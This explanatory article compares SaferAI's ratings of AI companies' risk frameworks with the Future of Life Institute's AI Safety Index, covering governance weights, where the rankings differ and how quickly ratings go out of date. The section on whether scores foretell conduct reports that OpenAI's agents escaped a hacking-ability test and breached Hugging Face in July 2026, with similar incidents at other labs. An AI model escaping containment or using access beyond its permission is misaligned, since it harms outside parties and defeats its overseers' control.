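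A company that copied the best provision any competitor had written for each criterion would score 54% overall. On governance alone it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, the widest gap among the four groups of criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt risk officers and board committees from banking or aviation but mostly haven't. In risk analysis, where copying the best provisions would yield only 39%, good methods may not exist yet.

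### How Microsoft's governance score adds up

Microsoft scored 25% on governance. The score has six parts, and the criteria within each part count equally.

- **Decision-making.** Microsoft received 75% for naming senior executives as risk owners and 75% for its rules on release decisions. It received 0% for a management risk committee and 0% for escalation procedures. The average is 37.5%.
- **Advice and challenge.** It received 25% for a Chief Responsible AI Officer whose duties are unclear, 25% for tracking risks and 25% for reporting them to senior managers and the board. It received 0% for an advisory committee, for people who can challenge management and for a central risk function.
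- **Audit.** The framework mentions independent internal audit, which earned 50%, but doesn't make clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure. Outside audit earned 10%.
- **Oversight.** Microsoft received 10% for a board risk committee and 0% for a separate body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- **Culture.** It received 75% for channels through which staff can raise concerns anonymously and without retaliation, but only 10% each for its leaders' stated commitment and its wider risk culture.
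- **Transparency.** It received 75% for reporting its risks, 90% for explaining its governance and 10% for sharing information with other companies and governments.

| Part | Weight | Microsoft's score | Points towards its total | Highest score of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 37.5% | 9.4 | G42, 54% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 12.5% | 2.5 | OpenAI, 48% |
| Audit | 20% | 30% | 6.0 | G42, 58% |
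| Oversight | 20% | 5% | 1.0 | Anthropic, 50% |
| Culture | 10% | 31.7% | 3.2 | Anthropic, 63% |
| Transparency | 5% | 58.3% | 2.9 | Anthropic and G42, 72% |
| Total | 100% | | 25.0 | Anthropic, 49% |

Averaging this 25% with Microsoft's scores in the other three groups (7%, 13% and 28%) gives its overall score of 18%.

The weights strongly affect the scores. If Microsoft described a board committee as fully as OpenAI does, its governance score would rise by 8 points. A perfect central risk function would add only 3.3 points, although it would probably do far more of the daily work. A separate oversight body can add up to 10 points. SaferAI chose these weights by its own judgement, but it publishes every line of its scoring, so readers who disagree can recalculate the totals.

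### What the frameworks leave out

The frameworks explain how a company will decide on a release much better than they explain who will challenge or check the decision. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their release rules. The median scores for an executive risk officer, a management risk committee and a central risk function were all 0%. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for internal audit.

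Companies promise outside audits more often. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to one every year and scored 90%. Anthropic scored 75% for reviews roughly once a year, but these covered only whether it followed its own procedures. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, a protection METR lacked when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

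Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored well for a board risk committee, with 90% each. On culture, eight companies scored 10% or less for building attention to risk into daily work. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, partly because it commits to regular safety drills.

G42 came third overall and second on governance, ahead of OpenAI. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. A framework written with the assessors' help will naturally meet more of their criteria, so G42's result doesn't mean that the scoring was unfair, but it does show that a company can raise its score by learning what assessors look for. Stelling and colleagues add that companies outside the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

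### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They used evidence available up to 3 June 2026, including news reports, model test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

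Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition (December 2025) to a C, Google DeepMind stayed at a C, and Meta rose from a D to a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed. This was still the latest edition in early December 2026.

The reviewers' main criticism of governance was that nobody clearly has the power to overrule management. They objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the group.

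The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

The *International AI Safety Report* does not grade companies. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the spread of companies' frameworks as an expansion of industry commitments. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks immature, with "significant evidence gaps". The series' earlier *Second key update* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, found that companies' implementation of their frameworks "can be mixed". The spread of frameworks is therefore evidence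 of companies' intentions, but not of reduced risk.

### Where the rankings differ

The table shows the five companies that both organisations rated. The index grades frameworks separately from "governance and accountability".

| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, governance | Index, overall | Index, frameworks | Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B- | B |
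| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | D | F |

SaferAI and the institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and both find independent oversight weak. Their agreement counts for less because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the frameworks domain, though its own reviewers chose the grades. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI also led a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

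The assessors disagree about Meta and Google. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead because Meta's framework describes more concrete paths to disaster and the outcomes the company must prevent, while Google often says only that it "may" act. The index also counts safety research and other work outside the framework, where Google is stronger. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

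The one-point difference between Google and Meta in SaferAI's ranking means very little. If Google's framework had mentioned internal audit the way Microsoft's does, Google would have scored about a point higher overall, level with Meta.

The two organisations also mean different things by governance. Three of the index's four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, and the fourth is about the company's legal structure. In SaferAI's scheme, staff's willingness to speak up accounts for only about 3% of the governance score, and most of the rest depends on committees, officers and audits.

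xAI shows how far promises and evidence can diverge. SaferAI gave it 58% for culture, the second-highest score, because its framework takes risk seriously in words, protects whistleblowers and says the company may survey employees about future developments. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

### Whether the scores foretell conduct

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a rough test of the ratings. In an index published days earlier, the institute had ranked OpenAI second overall and first for risk assessment, partly because the company tests its models for a broad range of dangers. In the breach, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of hacking ability. None of the six risk assessment indicators covers whether a company can contain its tests.

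SaferAI had also given OpenAI 90% for its methods of drawing out a model's full abilities, the highest score of the twelve. Such thorough testing gives a better estimate of a model's danger, but can itself be dangerous. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards during the July test to draw out the model's full abilities.

SaferAI's individual scores were more useful than the total. OpenAI scored 90% for both its advisory group and its board committee, but its published timeline shows no decision by either before the breach. It scored only 25% for escalation procedures, 10% for naming risk owners and 0% for a central risk function. These low scores better matched what went wrong, since staff noticed early signs but did not connect them or get them to someone who would stop the test.

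However, 25% was also the median score for escalation, so the same warning could have applied to half the industry. Anthropic scored 50%, Meta 10% and Google 0%, and all three had similar incidents. A fair comparison would also have to account for these companies running some of the most dangerous tests, which gives them more chances to fail than a company with weaker models.

The transparency scores match later conduct better. Anthropic (72%) and OpenAI (53%) themselves announced their part in the incidents, while Meta (33%) and Google (28%) confirmed theirs only after journalists had learned of them. But with only four companies, this pattern would occur by chance one time in six.

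### How the assessors answer

Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a company that manages risk well but publishes little, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share them. They also acknowledge checking whether a process exists on paper, not whether it is any good, so a company can score well for outside audit even if its auditor knows too little.

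The assessors mainly reply that they score only things a company ought to make public. A detailed promise may expose the company to lawsuits, but they see this exposure as the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. They also had a practical reason to limit what they score. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, counted research papers and reports on individual models too. This could favour companies that publish a lot, and a paper about one past test doesn't commit the company to repeating it.

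The Future of Life Institute collects evidence of what companies do as well as what their policies say. Its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. The evidence is limited because four companies did not answer the institute's survey. The institute also cannot check official reports, so it has to assume they are truthful.

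These replies are good reasons to take a low score seriously. If a framework doesn't say who can stop a release, outsiders have no promise to hold the company to, however careful its staff may be. The replies give much less reason to trust a high score, because Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders would need independent audits to tell whether a company keeps its promises. Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and those auditors could provide some of the evidence outsiders need.

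### How quickly ratings go out of date

A company can change its score by editing a document, even if its practices stay the same. Google's framework of February 2025 named three councils that could review its safety plans. The September version referred instead to an "appropriate governance function", and Google's score for advice and challenge fell. The councils may still do the same work, but the framework no longer commits Google to using them.

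xAI's revision of August 2025 dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and changed "would" to "may" throughout. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They want companies to publish a log of every change with the reasons for it, so that outsiders can distinguish a lesson learned from a promise withdrawn.

Anthropic explained its changes in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. GovAI calls that update the policy's most significant yet. But SaferAI's score of 34% for Anthropic is for a version from May 2025, which still contained the pledge. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, and in August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework. Before using a rating to choose an employer, an investment or a supplier, it helps to check which version of the company's framework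 was rated.
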